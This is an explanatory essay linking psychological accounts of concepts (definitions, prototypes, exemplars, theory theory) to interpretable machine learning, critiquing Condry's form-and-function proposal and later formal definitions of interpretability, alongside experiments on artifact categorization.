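# The psychology of concept formation as a basis for interpretable machine learning

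## Concepts in psychology and interpretability in machine learning

Concept formation is the process by which people come to treat different things as things of the same kind, and psychologists have run experiments on it for about a century. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program derives a model from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A model is a procedure that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bird". In the 1960s, machine learning researchers adopted the word "concept" for what a program learns when it sorts examples into kinds. Many models now in use contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model gets from input to output. Research on interpretability tries to make that process understandable, and in 2016 Nick Condry proposed that designers draw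 on psychological research on human concepts.

### Concept, category and feature

For example, the category of birds is a set of animals in the world, including every robin, penguin and ostrich. The concept of a bird is what a person has in mind that lets them classify an unfamiliar animal as a bird and infer other things about it, such as that it hatched from an egg. Features are the properties the person uses to describe animals when they do this, such as wings, feathers or a beak.

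Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, make the same distinction between concepts and categories, and point out that the features people attribute to something do not always match the category they put it in. For example, people attribute many features of fish to dolphins and whales, such as swimming, living in the sea and having fins, but still classify them as mammals.

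People categorize to reduce the number of distinctions they have to handle. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin (1956) observed in *A Study of Thinking* that people would need a vocabulary of some 7 million items to name every colour they can tell apart, but they get along with a dozen or so. However, anyone who responds to a thing as a member of its category will sometimes be wrong about the individual, as when someone is alarmed by one of the few rattlesnakes that don't warrant it.

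### Four accounts of what a concept is

Psychologists disagree about what the person has in mind. They have given four main answers, which differ fairly clearly in how they treat a bat seen at dusk. A bat has wings and flies, as most birds do, but it has fur and suckles its young. People waver over how to classify animals like this. Goldstone and colleagues describe experiments in which McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people the same questions about category membership on different occasions. People disagreed with each other, and their own answers were surprisingly inconsistent from one occasion to the next.

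The oldest view is that a concept is a definition. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, describes a definition as a rule that takes a set of properties and returns a truth value. If the rule for "bird" is "an animal with feathers", a bat fails it as completely as a brick does.

The best-known experiments supporting this account are by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin. As Hampton describes them, students saw 81 cards in a nine-by-nine array. The cards varied in the shape, colour and number of their figures and in their border, with three values for each feature. The experimenter chose a rule and pointed out one card that satisfied it. Students then chose other cards to ask about until they could state the rule. Cautious students changed one feature at a time, while bolder ones changed two and could rule out both at once if the new card still fitted. Students tended to find conjunctive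 rules, such as "black and square", most easily.

People can evidently form concepts by definition, and they seem to expect simple definitions. The experiments are weaker evidence about everyday concepts such as "bird", because the experimenters built their categories from rules. For most everyday words, nobody has found a rule that works. Even "unmarried man", which looks like a good definition of "bachelor", wrongly includes the Pope.

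In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis developed a second account, in which a concept is a prototype, or a summary of what members of the category are usually like. The prototype for "bird" might be small, feathered and able to fly, much like a robin. Researchers compute a prototype by taking either the most common value of each feature or the average. For four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, the first method gives a prototype with a 3-inch tail and the second gives one with a 4-inch tail. On this account, a person puts a new animal into the category whose prototype it most resembles. A bat has wings like the bird prototype and fur like the mammal prototype, so we would expect people to hesitate when classifying it, and perhaps to answer differently on another day.

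The finding usually cited for prototypes comes from a 1968 study by Posner and Keele, who used patterns of nine dots. They made each category by choosing one pattern as the prototype and shifting its dots at random by small amounts. Participants trained only on the shifted versions. They later classified the prototypes, which they had never seen, more accurately than new shifted versions. Posner and Keele concluded that participants had extracted the central pattern themselves.

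The exemplar account weakens that conclusion. On this account, people remember individual cases rather than extracting a summary, and they classify a new thing by its similarity to those cases. A prototype lies close to all the patterns that the experimenters made from it, so its total similarity to the remembered patterns is high even if nobody has stored the prototype.

Exemplar models also give close matches extra weight. Medin and Schaffer's 1978 version multiplies the similarities on separate features instead of adding them. Suppose a matching feature counts as 1 and a mismatching feature as 0.2. A remembered animal that differs from the bat in one feature then has a similarity of 0.2, and one that differs in two has a similarity of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An animal that differs in one feature therefore weighs as much as five that differ in two. What a person calls the bat would depend on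 which animals that person has met. For example, someone who has spent many evenings watching swallows has more near matches among the birds.

In line with this, Goldstone and colleagues report that doctors diagnosed skin disorders better when a case resembled one they had seen before, even when the resemblance lay in features they knew to be irrelevant to the diagnosis. A definition would have left those features out. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, uses "exemplar" more narrowly to mean a single representative instance, such as one actual sparrow, whereas the models that Goldstone and colleagues discuss store many or all instances.

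The fourth account is called the "theory theory". Its supporters hold that a concept belongs to a body of explanatory beliefs, and that people classify a thing by asking what would explain it. Murphy and Medin gave the example of a man who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. Observers may conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though hardly anyone's concept of drunkenness includes jumping into pools. Someone who knows a little biology will classify the bat in the same way. Live birth and milk point to descent from other mammals, and wings can evolve more than once, so the bat is a mammal whatever it looks like.

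In 1989, Rips tested whether people classify things by overall resemblance. His participants read a story about a bird that toxic waste changes until it looks like an insect. They judged the animal more similar to an insect but said it was still a bird. This result is hard to explain if people classify by overall resemblance, because the two judgments should then agree.

None of the four accounts has won, and Goldstone and colleagues note that researchers tend to find evidence for whichever account their materials favour. Categories made from simple rules yield evidence for rules, and distortions of a single pattern yield evidence for prototypes. Exemplar models do best where a category has exceptions that people must memorize, and the theory theory does best where people already know something about the subject. Goldstone and colleagues think that people have several strategies and switch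 between them. Another experiment by Rips supports this view. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across. They tended to judge it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, since quarters cannot be that large. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a richer description of the object, people relied on similarity again and chose the quarter for both judgments.

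### Concept learning as a yes-or-no function

Machine learning adopted the definition-based account of concepts and made it precise. The standard wording comes from a textbook by Mitchell (1997), which defines concept learning in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* as "inferring a boolean-valued function from training examples of its input and output". A mathematical function gives one output for each input, and a Boolean function's output is either true or false. The concept "bird" becomes a function that gives true for every bird and false for every other animal.

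Mitchell works through a smaller case in which a program has to use data from four days to learn which days a man named Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport.

| Day | Sky | Wind | Air | Water | Humidity | Forecast | Enjoys sport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Strong | Warm | Warm | Normal | Same | Yes |
| 2 | Sunny | Strong | Warm | Warm | High | Same | Yes |
| 3 | Rainy | Strong | Cold | Warm | High | Change | No |
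| 4 | Sunny | Strong | Warm | Cool | High | Change | Yes |

Find-S, the simplest of Mitchell's learning procedures, starts with a rule that rejects every day and loosens it only as far as each "yes" example requires. After day 1, the rule is an exact copy of day 1. Day 2 has different humidity but is also a "yes", so humidity drops out. Day 3 is a "no", and Find-S skips all such examples (the rule already rejects day 3). Day 4 is a "yes" with a different water temperature and forecast, so both drop out. The final rule is "sunny, warm air, strong wind".

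The procedure gets this far on four examples because Mitchell allows it very few rules. The six features can describe 96 different days, and 96 days permit 2^96 different yes-or-no functions, about 8 × 10^28. Only 973 of these are conjunctions of the kind that Find-S can express. If the program could consider every function, exactly half of those that fit the examples would classify any day outside the table as yes and half as no, so the program would have no basis for classifying that day. Mitchell calls such a restriction or preference an inductive bias. No learner can generalize without one, and here it comes from the person who chose the features and the type of rule.

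Even with only 973 rules to choose from, six fit all four examples, including "sunny" alone and "warm air" alone. Find-S is designed to pick the most specific of the six.

This set-up resembles the card experiments of Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, who also described each object by a few features with a few values each, fixed a hidden rule in advance, and had the learner narrow down hypotheses from examples marked as fitting the rule or not. Mitchell credits their book as an early study of human concept learning, and names a 1963 program by Hunt and Hovland as an early attempt to automate the process. One difference is that the students chose which cards to ask about, while Find-S uses the examples it is given.

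Machine learning left out a larger part of the book. Bruner and colleagues distinguished formal categories, which people specify by the properties of their members, from affective and functional ones. Affective categories group things that arouse the same feeling. Functional categories group things that meet the requirement of some task, such as "things large enough and strong enough to plug this hole in the dike". A Boolean function can list which things would plug the hole, but the list contains no information about the dike. They also held that people invent categories and keep those that help them predict, whereas in Mitchell's task the right answer exists before the learning starts.

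The words in the table make no difference to the program either. Find-S would go through the same steps if "sunny" were replaced with "value 1" throughout, because it lacks the human reader's knowledge of what sunshine has to do with water sports.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand and predict what a model does. One could store Aldo's rule as three words, as a list of 96 days with a yes or no beside each, or as the numerical weights of a neural network, which computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic units. All three could give the same answer for every possible day, but a person could learn the three words in a moment, would need patience with the list, and could do very little with the weights.

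The definition mentions a given person because the same model can be clear to one person but not to another. A sailor who hears "strong wind" has a better idea of what to expect than someone who has never had to judge the wind. A physician may easily understand a rule that refers to the level of some enzyme, while the patient may find it meaningless.

The task matters just as much. Someone who wants to predict the program's output for Saturday needs only the rule, but someone deciding whether to believe that output needs more. In the table, the wind was strong on all four days, so the program has no evidence that Aldo dislikes a light wind. The rule requires a strong wind only because Find-S was never given an example that would have removed that condition. A reader could predict every output correctly and still form a false belief about Aldo.

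People can make a system interpretable in two ways. They can build a model that others can understand by reading it directly, such as the rule about Aldo or a short decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. Or they can train a model without regard to readability and add an explanation afterwards. For a neural network that recognizes birds in photographs, the explanation might be a map of the parts of the picture that most affected the output, or a simple rule fitted to imitate the network's answers.

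An explanation added to a model is separate from it and can be wrong about it. If a rule that imitates a network agrees with it on 95 photographs out of 100, the rule misdescribes what the network did on the other five, and the user cannot tell from the rule which five those are. Designers often accept these errors because adding the explanation separately lets them use whichever model performs best.

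Models that are understandable by design avoid that gap but have other problems. A rule with three conditions is easy to grasp, but if it has three hundred, a reader can check any one of them and still not know what the whole rule will do. The conditions must also refer to features the reader knows, and someone has to supply those features. In Mitchell's table, they are already given. A deep neural network, one with many layers, learns its own. Otsuka describes how such networks represent each word or picture as a long list of numbers, so that similar things end up close together. These numbers have no names attached. The builders of early expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgment of specialists such as doctors, instead tried to get the features and rules from human experts. This proved to be one of the main obstacles in early AI research and, as Otsuka notes, became known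 as "Feigenbaum's bottleneck".

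## The argument that concepts are functions in context

The builders of expert systems tried to get their rules from specialists. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), Ryszard Michalski, an early machine learning researcher, asked for programs that learned their rules from data instead. Under his comprehensibility postulate, the results should be symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might give after studying the same cases. A reader should be able to grasp each part of a description as a single unit and put it directly into ordinary language.

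The rule "sunny, warm air, strong wind" meets this demand, since a friend of Aldo's might have said the same, but a set of network weights with identical outputs does not. The postulate gives designers a goal, but it doesn't explain why an expert's description is understandable, and it makes the expert the standard even when the reader is a patient or a customer. Condry (2016), in *Meaningful Models*, looked for an explanation in psychology, with non-experts in mind. He doesn't cite Michalski, but he starts from a similar complaint, that a model is powerless unless people can interpret it.

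### From features to functions

Condry treats interpretability as a signalling problem. A model's output has to convey a specific meaning to its user, so he first asks how people attach meanings to symbols.

Condry's answer begins with what psychologists call implicit learning. People constantly pick up patterns that they never set out to learn and cannot describe. Arthur Reber opened the field in the 1960s with experiments in which people memorized strings of letters that followed hidden rules. When they then judged whether new strings followed the rules, they were right more often than chance would predict, though they could hardly say what the rules were. Condry holds that this kind of learning supplies the features from which people build concepts. He relies on Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut, who argued that people learn new features when their categories require them.

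A concept forms when the mind pairs a set of features with a symbol. Condry compares it to an entry in a programmer's dictionary, where a key retrieves a value. The key "dog" might retrieve "furry: yes, ears: 2, legs: 4, tail: yes". The key is usually a word, but it can be an image, a sound or a smell. This sketch of an entry describes a cat just as well, so telling the two animals apart requires more than these features.

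On this view, a word has no meaning of its own. "Tree" means nothing to someone who knows no English, while an English speaker connects it to a set of features and can see that "forest" is a similar concept because the features overlap. Condry finds support in latent semantic analysis, which uses texts to build a kind of map that places words with similar uses close together. The success of such maps is evidence that relations between words carry much of their meaning, but not that a person could understand a model by looking at such a map.

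The features that a symbol calls up also depend on the situation, so Condry defines meaning as the set of features associated with a symbol, given a context. He argues that shared language draws people's meanings together into a standard form, so this definition need not leave everyone with private meanings. He cites Goldstone and Rogosky, who simulated the matching of concepts between different systems.

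He then splits concepts into form and function. In "I'm going to the store" and "I'm heading to the store", the words "going" and "heading" have the same meaning, so they are two forms of one function. In "I'm heading the soccer ball", the form "heading" has a different function.

His other example uses physical objects instead of words. A small grey stone that weighs two pounds lies on a sheet of paper. Its size, colour and weight are its form. In this context the stone presses the paper down, so Condry writes that its meaning is "paper weight". He adds that the paper supports the stone, so the paper's meaning relative to the stone is "ground". A heavy mug would also hold the paper in place.

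Condry intends the terms "function" and "form" to improve on part of the theory theory. He draws on Carey, and on Gopnik and Meltzoff, who study how children's concepts change. They distinguish core features, which are the deepest causes of what a thing is, from peripheral features, which only tend to accompany them. Condry thinks this distinction describes concepts well but is hard to use in technical work, so he replaces the core with function and the periphery with form.

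Condry concludes that a concept is a function from inputs to an output, because a thing's function consists in its interaction with a context, and an interaction relates inputs to an output. A machine learning model is also a function from inputs to an output, which is why Condry moves from the psychology of concepts to advice for people who build models.

### The three design proposals

Condry first advises authors to state what inputs a model requires, what its output is for and where its usefulness ends. A doctor might have one model to assess quality of life, another to detect anomalies and a third to search DNA sequences, and needs to know which does what. If a model is fit only for exploring data, its authors should emphasize that any finding needs separate confirmation. They should also explain which parts carry over to a new setting and which need tuning again. Under the same heading,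 Condry asks authors to keep the number of attributes small, for example by ranking the variables or using an algorithm that eliminates weights from a network.

Most of this advice belongs in any competent manual, and it takes no theory of concepts to see that doctors should know what a program is for. The advice about attributes has even less to do with form and function. Condry's reasons are that a smaller model is simpler and, especially in a small study, less likely to overfit (pick up accidents of the data it was built from). Given the psychology he sets out, he should have asked which attributes remain. A classifier that uses only three pixels has very few attributes, but its users have no concept for any of them.

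He also wants authors to fit a model into a process that people already follow, so that its place in the process helps show what it means. This proposal depends on his argument more than the other two do. Suppose a program gives a scan a score of 0.8. If a hospital uses the score to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, 0.8 means "look at this soon". If the radiologist sees the score after finding nothing, it means "look again". The number and its calculation are the same in both cases. I.T. departments do not usually plan for people to misread the score when the hospital moves it from one step to the other, but someone who accepts Condry's definition of meaning would expect them to.

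His own example is less relevant. He notes that early in the development of a diagnostic imaging program, nobody can prove that it works, but people can discover that it doesn't, and they should do so quickly. This is sensible advice about testing, but it has little to do with how users understand the program.

The remaining proposal is to build a front end, the part of a program that its users see, in terms they know. Condry describes it as a translation between the model's direct output and a non-expert. Psychology does contribute to this proposal. Condry quotes Stefan Rüping's rule of thumb that people tend to find understandable what they already know. If that is right, a designer has to find out which concepts the users have before choosing labels.

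However, the measures he recommends do not show whether the translation succeeded. They come from research on user experience, and include whether users would recommend the tool, whether it makes their work more efficient and what its worst usability problems are. People can recommend a tool they misunderstand. He also mentions that business managers are more likely to accept a recommendation in business terms, but they may not understand it any better. He insists that designers must plan for interpretability from the start, but they can put a front end on any model, including one that nobody understands.

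### Three senses of "function"

The argument depends on the word "function", which Condry uses in three senses. A function can be a mapping, a rule that gives an output for each input, like the relation between inputs and output in the last step of the argument. It can be a purpose, or what a thing is for, as with the paperweight. It can also be a role, meaning how a concept interacts with the other concepts in its system. "Going" and "heading", for example, share a role in sentences about stores.

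Mapping, purpose and role can be separated. The rule about Aldo is one mapping that can serve different purposes. A windsurfing school could use it to decide when to offer him a lesson, and a burglar could use it to decide when his house will be empty. If the school later finds a more accurate rule, it changes the mapping but keeps the purpose. A person can also know the role of "Tuesday", its fixed place between Monday and Wednesday, without any idea of what Tuesday would be for.

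So the last step fails. The stone's meaning may lie in its purpose, and we can describe its interaction with the paper as a mapping, but it doesn't follow that its meaning is a mapping. If meanings were mappings, the three-word rule about Aldo and a set of network weights with the same outputs would have the same meaning and be equally easy to understand. Condry can't accept that, because the difference between them is why he wants a front end.

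The meaning of "form" also shifts. In the sentences about heading, the form is the word, which corresponds to the key in the dictionary. In the example of the stone, the form is its size, colour and weight, which are features and would have been part of the value. The weight isn't peripheral either, because a two-gram pebble wouldn't hold the paper down. Condry says that form can change as long as the object keeps its function, but this is true by definition, so a designer can't use it to work out which properties can safely change.

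Function in context also can't easily replace core features, because the core is supposed to stay the same when the context changes. Rips's participants still called the bird a bird when it had come to look like an insect. Likewise, the stone is a stone both while it lies on the paper and after somebody takes the paper away. Condry's account suits what Bruner and colleagues called functional categories, such as things that could plug a hole in a dike, much better than it suits "bird" or "stone".

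The paper also reports no experiment. Condry did not build a model based on his proposals or ask users to read one. The psychological research he cites is about how people acquire concepts and use words, and it is unclear whether any of it applies to people reading a classifier's output.

In his defence, the three senses of "function" usually go together in things that people design. An engineer makes a thermostat switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 because its purpose is to keep a room comfortable, and its role is to connect a thermometer to a boiler. Anyone who knows the purpose can guess most of the mapping. So users could plausibly predict a model's behaviour better if its developers told them its purpose. But a learned mapping can depart from its purpose, as when a network meant to recognize birds responds to the sky behind them, and users who reason from the purpose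 will then confidently make wrong predictions.

Condry was also right that interpretability research had neglected the question of what readers already know and how that affects what they take from an output. By his account, most of this research in 2016 dealt with how interpretability relates to accuracy, with the choice of algorithms and features, or with visualization. Researchers can test his answer to the question, for instance by giving two groups the same model, telling only one group its purpose and context, and comparing how well each group predicts the model's outputs.

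### When a translation is correct

If a front end is a translation, one needs a way to tell whether it is a good one. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal test, adapted in part from the logician Alfred Tarski. For Tarski, one theory is interpretable in another if some translation of its language turns all its theorems into theorems of the other theory.

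Barbiero and colleagues replace the two theories with a model and a user. They consider a model interpretable to a user if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer the user would work out from a translation of the input. This condition, which they call inference equivariance, is *τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*, where *m* is the model, *h* is the user's inference and *τ* is the translation.

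The example is a model with two inputs and one output, each of which is 0 or 1. At first nobody knows what the numbers stand for. Someone then proposes to translate the first input as "one", the second as "red" and the output as "even".

| Input | Output | Translated input | Translated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | not one, red | even |
| (0, 0) | 1 | not one, not red | even |
| (1, 0) | 0 | one, not red | not even |

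For the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The other route translates the input itself, as "not one, not red". A user who knows that the objects are all zeros and ones concludes that the object is a zero and therefore even, so both routes give the same answer.

The table leaves out one possible input, a red one, or (1, 1). If the model gives 1 for it, the two routes give different results, because the translation is "even" while the user would infer "odd". Barbiero and colleagues allow for this by treating interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model can be interpretable for some inputs and not for others. But someone would have to check every input to know that the model is interpretable for all of them.

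Checking every combination of two yes-or-no inputs takes four checks. Each further input doubles the number, so *D* inputs take 2^*D* checks. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels, smaller than most icons on a screen, has 100 inputs and needs 2^100 checks, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion checks a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

A small set of concepts can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose a few concept values contain all the information in the picture that is relevant to the output. Then checking each combination of those values is enough. Two yes-or-no concepts, such as "one" and "red", have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. Each check covers every picture with the same values, so checking one red zero covers all red zeros, regardless of position or handwriting.

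Barbiero and colleagues prove that the number of steps falls in this way, but the proof assumes that the concepts lose no relevant information and that the translation is sound. Most of the difficulty is in checking those assumptions. The model has to compute its value for "red" from the pixels, and the number of possible pictures on which that value might differ from the user's judgment is as large as before. In practice, people compare the two on a sample of pictures and assume that the rest are similar. Mitchell's learning programs had the same problem with days outside the table, except that it concerned the final answer instead of the concepts.

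They define soundness using a definition of concepts. A concept is a set of descriptions together with a set of objects, where each set determines the other. For "red", one collects everything the word is true of, then finds the descriptions true of all those things, and gets back to "red". A translation is sound if it preserves this connection for the same objects. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words are true of the same things, but translating it into "unum", the Latin for "one", is not, since a red zero is red but is not a one. Condry's dictionary pairs a word with features, while this definition pairs it with the members of a category, so two people can check a translation by pointing at objects.

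Labels can mislead users even when the translation is sound. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with Latin labels that calls a zero "unum" and then correctly answers "par", or "even". If the translator renders "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", the two routes agree perfectly. But a user who reads "unum" in its ordinary sense of "one" will think the model classified the object as a one and then called it even. To correct this, someone has to compare the labels with known examples and rename them.

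Even with the right labels, matching outputs may not amount to understanding. In a follow-up paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) say that a user must be able to predict the model's output, but that this is not enough. Among other things, they now also require a model structure that the user can reason about.

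Their example is a model with two users, a student and a researcher, that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The student can only think in weighted sums, with a weight *w*₁ for the first input, a weight *w*₂ for the second and a constant *b*. To match the model, the totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b*, must both be high. The totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*, must both be low. This is impossible, because each pair adds up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. The researcher can also handle a correction that applies only when both inputs are 1, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

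*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the theory, with three requirements for a model whose user has a fixed vocabulary and limited time. First, each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. Second, fixing the concept values must fix the output, so if the model recognizes an apple because it is small and round, a different background must not change the answer. Third, the rules must be short enough for the user to follow. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built to these requirements perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, although the evaluation is their own.

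All three papers formalize Condry's "function" as a mapping and leave out purpose. A user could therefore pass the test for every input and still not know what the model was for or whether to use it on a particular patient. The definitions also idealize the user. The formal theory takes as given which vocabulary a real nurse or loan officer has and what kinds of rule they can follow, but someone has to discover those facts.

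### Matching concepts by changing one thing at a time

Detectors for different properties can agree on a sample by accident. If every 0 in a collection of pictures is red and every 1 is black, a detector for redness and a detector for zeros will agree on the whole collection. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose a causal test that would distinguish them. The test is to change one property, leave the others as they are, and observe what happens inside the model.

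In this account, interpretability is communication between a machine and a specific person. Various factors in the world cause an observation, such as a photograph, which the person describes with their own concepts and the machine represents with numbers. The person's concepts don't have to be the underlying causes. Nearly everyone can use the concept "redness" to describe an apple, but few people understand the biological processes that make it look ripe.

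Marconato and colleagues describe concept matching as a game in which a person transfers names to the machine's values. The person has a knob for each property and can watch the values as the knobs turn. If the size knob changes one value and no other knob does, the person can name that value "size".

For this to work, each value must depend on only one of the person's concepts, a property researchers call disentanglement. Marconato and colleagues show that disentanglement isn't sufficient for interpretability, though many have regarded it as a mark of it. Suppose a value depends on size alone, but objects of 10, 11 and 12 centimetres give it the values 4, 1 and 3. The value contains all the information about size, but a rise in it doesn't show whether the object has grown. They therefore also require that the value, on average, move in only one direction as the concept increases. They call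 a representation that meets both conditions aligned.

Alignment also rules out leakage, in which the concept values carry information to the output that is not part of the concepts' meaning. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of a white shape on a black background. A network learns to predict the shape and its size from labelled pictures in which the shape is always in the centre. Once the network is frozen, another program has to use only those predictions to determine whether a shape lies nearer the top right corner or the bottom left one. Neither shape nor size depends on position, so the program should do no better than chance. In practice it does better, so the values for shape and size must contain information about position, which a user who reads "small square" would have no reason to suspect.

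Some concepts are causally related. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, but painting it doesn't make it hotter. A person who knows this would expect a model's value for colour to change when somebody changes the temperature, and its value for temperature to stay the same when somebody changes only the colour. Marconato and colleagues show that an extended form of alignment, which matches groups of related values, preserves these causal relations. It also allows the model to represent temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, since both values depend on the same underlying factor. The causal account therefore captures some of what Condry meant by role, because part of having the concept of temperature is knowing how temperature affects other things.

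Barbiero and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition needs neither a causal model nor access to the factors behind the data. This does make the definition easier to apply to an existing collection of pictures. But varying those factors would immediately expose the mislabelled Latin model, because the value called "unum" would fall as the object changed from a zero to a one.

The practical problem is finding a way to change one concept while everything else stays the same. A programmer who generates pictures of simple shapes can do this with the size of a square, but no one can do it with the malignancy of a tumour in an existing scan. Where the model spreads a concept over several values, the person also has to be able to anticipate how these will change together. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on what a person knows and can keep in mind, and that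 assessing it takes user studies.

### Functions among features

An older functional approach to concepts concerns how the features within a single concept depend on each other. Otsuka traces it to the German philosopher Hermann Lotze, who argued in 1874 that a concept is more than the sum of its features. Instead of S = a + b + c, Lotze wrote S = F(a, b, c), where F stands for how the features determine one another. An animal must have some means of moving, breathing and reproducing, and these have to suit each other. Flying animals, for example, usually have lungs rather than gills. If any combination of features could make a concept, "red juicy food", formed from cherries and raw meat, would be as good a concept as any other.

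By this standard, Condry's entry for "dog" is a mere sum, because it lists fur, ears, legs and a tail but not how they are connected. A model's front end could have the same gap if it showed users the important features but not which combinations of them can occur.

Dependence among features also makes small concept sets like those of Barbiero and colleagues plausible. Barbiero and colleagues assume that real data fill only a small region of all possible combinations, which machine learning researchers call the manifold hypothesis. Otsuka explains it with height and weight. These are two dimensions on a chart, but if one depended closely on the other, people would all lie near a single curve, and one number would nearly be enough to place each person. Most arrangements of a hundred black and white pixels do not look like anything, so there is some reason to hope that a few concepts can stand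 in for the pixels.

Lotze's F is a relation inside a concept, whereas Condry is interested in the relation between a concept and its context. Otsuka's example of "healthy food" shows how the two might fit together. A function maps each food to its nutritional values, such as calories, fibre and protein. The category consists of the foods whose values fall in a certain region, with few calories and plenty of fibre and protein. Kale and lentils both qualify, although they look and taste quite different. The concept includes both the mapping, which comes from what people know about nutrition, and people's purpose in choosing food, which determines the region. The two are distinct. A polar explorer, who needs as many calories as possible, would keep the mapping but choose another region.

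Otsuka offers this as mathematics and makes no claim that people think in this way, which is a question for experiments.

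## Experiments on form, purpose and context

Psychologists had tested Condry's main claims long before he made them. If function is the core of a concept, people should sort things by what they are for, even when a thing looks unusual. If meaning depends on context, different facts about a thing should come to mind in different situations. Most of the experiments on function used artifacts, or objects made by people, because participants can name a purpose for nearly every artifact.

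### Purpose against appearance

Lance Rips published an experiment with artifacts in 1989, alongside his story about the bird. In one case, an object looked like an umbrella, but its designer had meant it to be a lampshade. People judged it more similar to an umbrella, yet they tended to classify it as a lampshade. This result supports Condry's view, since people tended to classify the object by its intended purpose despite its appearance.

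Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested function by a stricter standard. If the function of a sweater is the core of the concept, then having that function should be both necessary and sufficient for being a sweater. They tested necessity and sufficiency separately. First they asked 20 people to describe the functions of common artifacts in enough detail to tell each one from similar things. Other groups then tried to name each artifact from either its function or its typical physical features. Twelve artifacts passed both checks.

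In the first experiment, 40 people read descriptions of things that had the usual function but either normal or odd physical features. For example, the normal sweater was wool, with buttons down the front and sleeves that ended in small openings. The odd one was rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves. In both descriptions, people wore the sweater over a shirt for extra warmth. Participants rated whether each thing belonged to the category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 meaning "can't decide". The normal things averaged 6.58 and the odd ones 4.35. Five of the twelve odd things scored below 4.

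The second experiment kept the physical features normal and varied the function. Another 56 people read descriptions of objects, such as a wedge-shaped thing with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. Items with their usual function, which for the boat was carrying people over water, averaged 6.54. The other versions scored as follows.

| Type of function | Boat example | Mean rating | Artifacts above 4 (of 12) |
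|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Holds criminals or exiles offshore | 5.17 | 11 |
| Bizarre | Shelters and transports marine animals on their way back to the wild | 4.67 | 9 |
| Usual function ruled out | Collects sea life under sterile conditions, with no people ever on board | 4.14 | 7 |

Malt and Johnson concluded that function is neither sufficient nor necessary for category membership. Their evidence against necessity is weaker than their evidence against sufficiency. Objects without the usual function had a mean rating of 4.14, barely above "can't decide", so people seem to have been unsure about them rather than convinced that they belonged. Still, both physical features and function seem to matter. Changing all the listed physical features lowered the ratings by 2.23 points, and ruling out the usual function lowered them by 2.40. These numbers can't be used to tell which matters more,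 because the two kinds of change have no common unit.

Malt and Johnson argue that describing the functions more broadly would include too much. If a boat's function were to carry anything at all over water, the unmanned collector would qualify, but so would rafts and life preservers. The problem gets worse with broader categories. "Made to get people from one place to another without much effort" covers most vehicles, but also escalators.

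Their results are compatible with Rips's. His participants had two familiar categories to choose between, and they chose according to the object's purpose. The people who read about the rubber garment had no second familiar category to put it in, and its purpose was not enough to make it clearly a sweater.

### How purpose, structure and use combine

Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman studied the components of function in a series of experiments published in 2004. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) describe the materials as stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In the mop story, Jane wants to wipe up a spill, so she ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John finds the object, wants to wipe up another spill and presses the cloth against the liquid. Other versions spoiled one element: what the maker intended, what the user wanted,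 how the object was built or what the user did with it. For instance, the experimenters spoiled the structure by replacing the cloth with plastic bags.

People rated on a seven-point scale whether the story illustrated the function of a mop and whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop. The table shows the average fall in these ratings across the three objects.

| Spoiled element | Fall in function rating | Fall in naming rating |
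|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| User's goal | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| User's action | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Structure | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Chaigneau and colleagues explain the first column by the order of causes. Cloth and pressing dry the floor directly, while Jane's intention and John's goal affect it only through what she builds and what he does. Once people know the object is cloth and John pressed it on the puddle, they learn little more from Jane's plans. If they don't know what the object is made of, her plans are useful evidence, because someone who wants a mop is unlikely to choose plastic bags. The more distant causes still had some influence, since in another experiment spoiling both the intention and the goal lowered the ratings more than spoiling either one.

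These results fit poorly with Condry's distinction. The difference between cloth and plastic is one of form, since it concerns the particular qualities of the instance, yet it changed people's judgments of function far more than the maker's intention did. In *The Role of Function in Categories*, Chaigneau and Barsalou (2008) conclude more generally that function is a system of relations linking an object's structure, its setting, what people do with it and why someone made it, rather than a separate property.

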